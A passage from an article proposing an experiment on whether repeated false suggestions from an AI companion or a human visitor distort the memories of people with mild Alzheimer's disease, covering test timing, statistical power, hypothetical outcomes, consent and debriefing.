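The first two partners would misstate four details once, misstate another four on each of the five days, and leave the last four alone. If a participant made a harmless mistake, the software would reply with either "Yes, that's right" or "I see", chosen at random, and would prompt the visitor to do the same. This would test the effect of agreement separately from that of an added detail.

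A researcher who didn't know which details were false would test everyone an hour after the last conversation and again a week later. Participants would first describe the visit freely, then choose between the true detail, the suggested one and a new one. Wiechert and colleagues had to allow for participants' wish to give the expected answer. To counter this, the researcher would say just before the second test that other people may have got things wrong and that participants should answer only from what they saw. With this timing, nobody would need to remember the warning for more than a few minutes.

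With 30 people in a group, the study could usually detect an increase of about 18 percentage points from the unmentioned details to those mentioned daily, assuming the increase has a standard deviation of 35 points across people. Comparing the companion with the visitor across all three diagnostic groups would involve 90 people on each side and could detect a gap of about 15 points.

Suppose people with mild Alzheimer's disease chose the false version of 20% of the details no one had mentioned to them and 45% of the details they had heard about daily, and these rates were the same after an hour and after a week. Repeated suggestion would have had a lasting effect. If the 45% rate fell to 22% over the week, forgetting the suggestions would have protected them. If the human visitor produced the same results as the AI companion, the danger would come from the suggestions themselves, and there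 would be little reason to single out AI except for how often people talk to it.

Consent is the hardest part. Participants should know beforehand that they will hear some incorrect things about the visit and that the researchers will correct them. This is honest, but it also warns participants, and healthy ones are more likely to remember the warning, which could make people with dementia look more suggestible by comparison. The researchers could reduce this by asking everyone at each test whether they remember the warning, and reporting the results separately for those who don't. They should also ask for consent again each day, stop if someone becomes distressed, and exclude people with delusions.

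Afterwards, participants would watch the recording and take home the herb and a captioned photograph. The researchers would say "The can was green" without repeating the false colour. They would check again after a month, since a single correction might not last. Skurnik and colleagues took a similar precaution with their health claims. Every claim, even those labelled false, was accurate according to medical websites, and participants went home with a printed list.

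The experiment would only show what happens to a week-old memory of a watering can, but Joan's memory of Scarborough has had about seventy years to fade or to become a favourite story. Researchers can't ethically plant a false childhood holiday in someone with dementia to find out whether the same thing happens with a memory that old.
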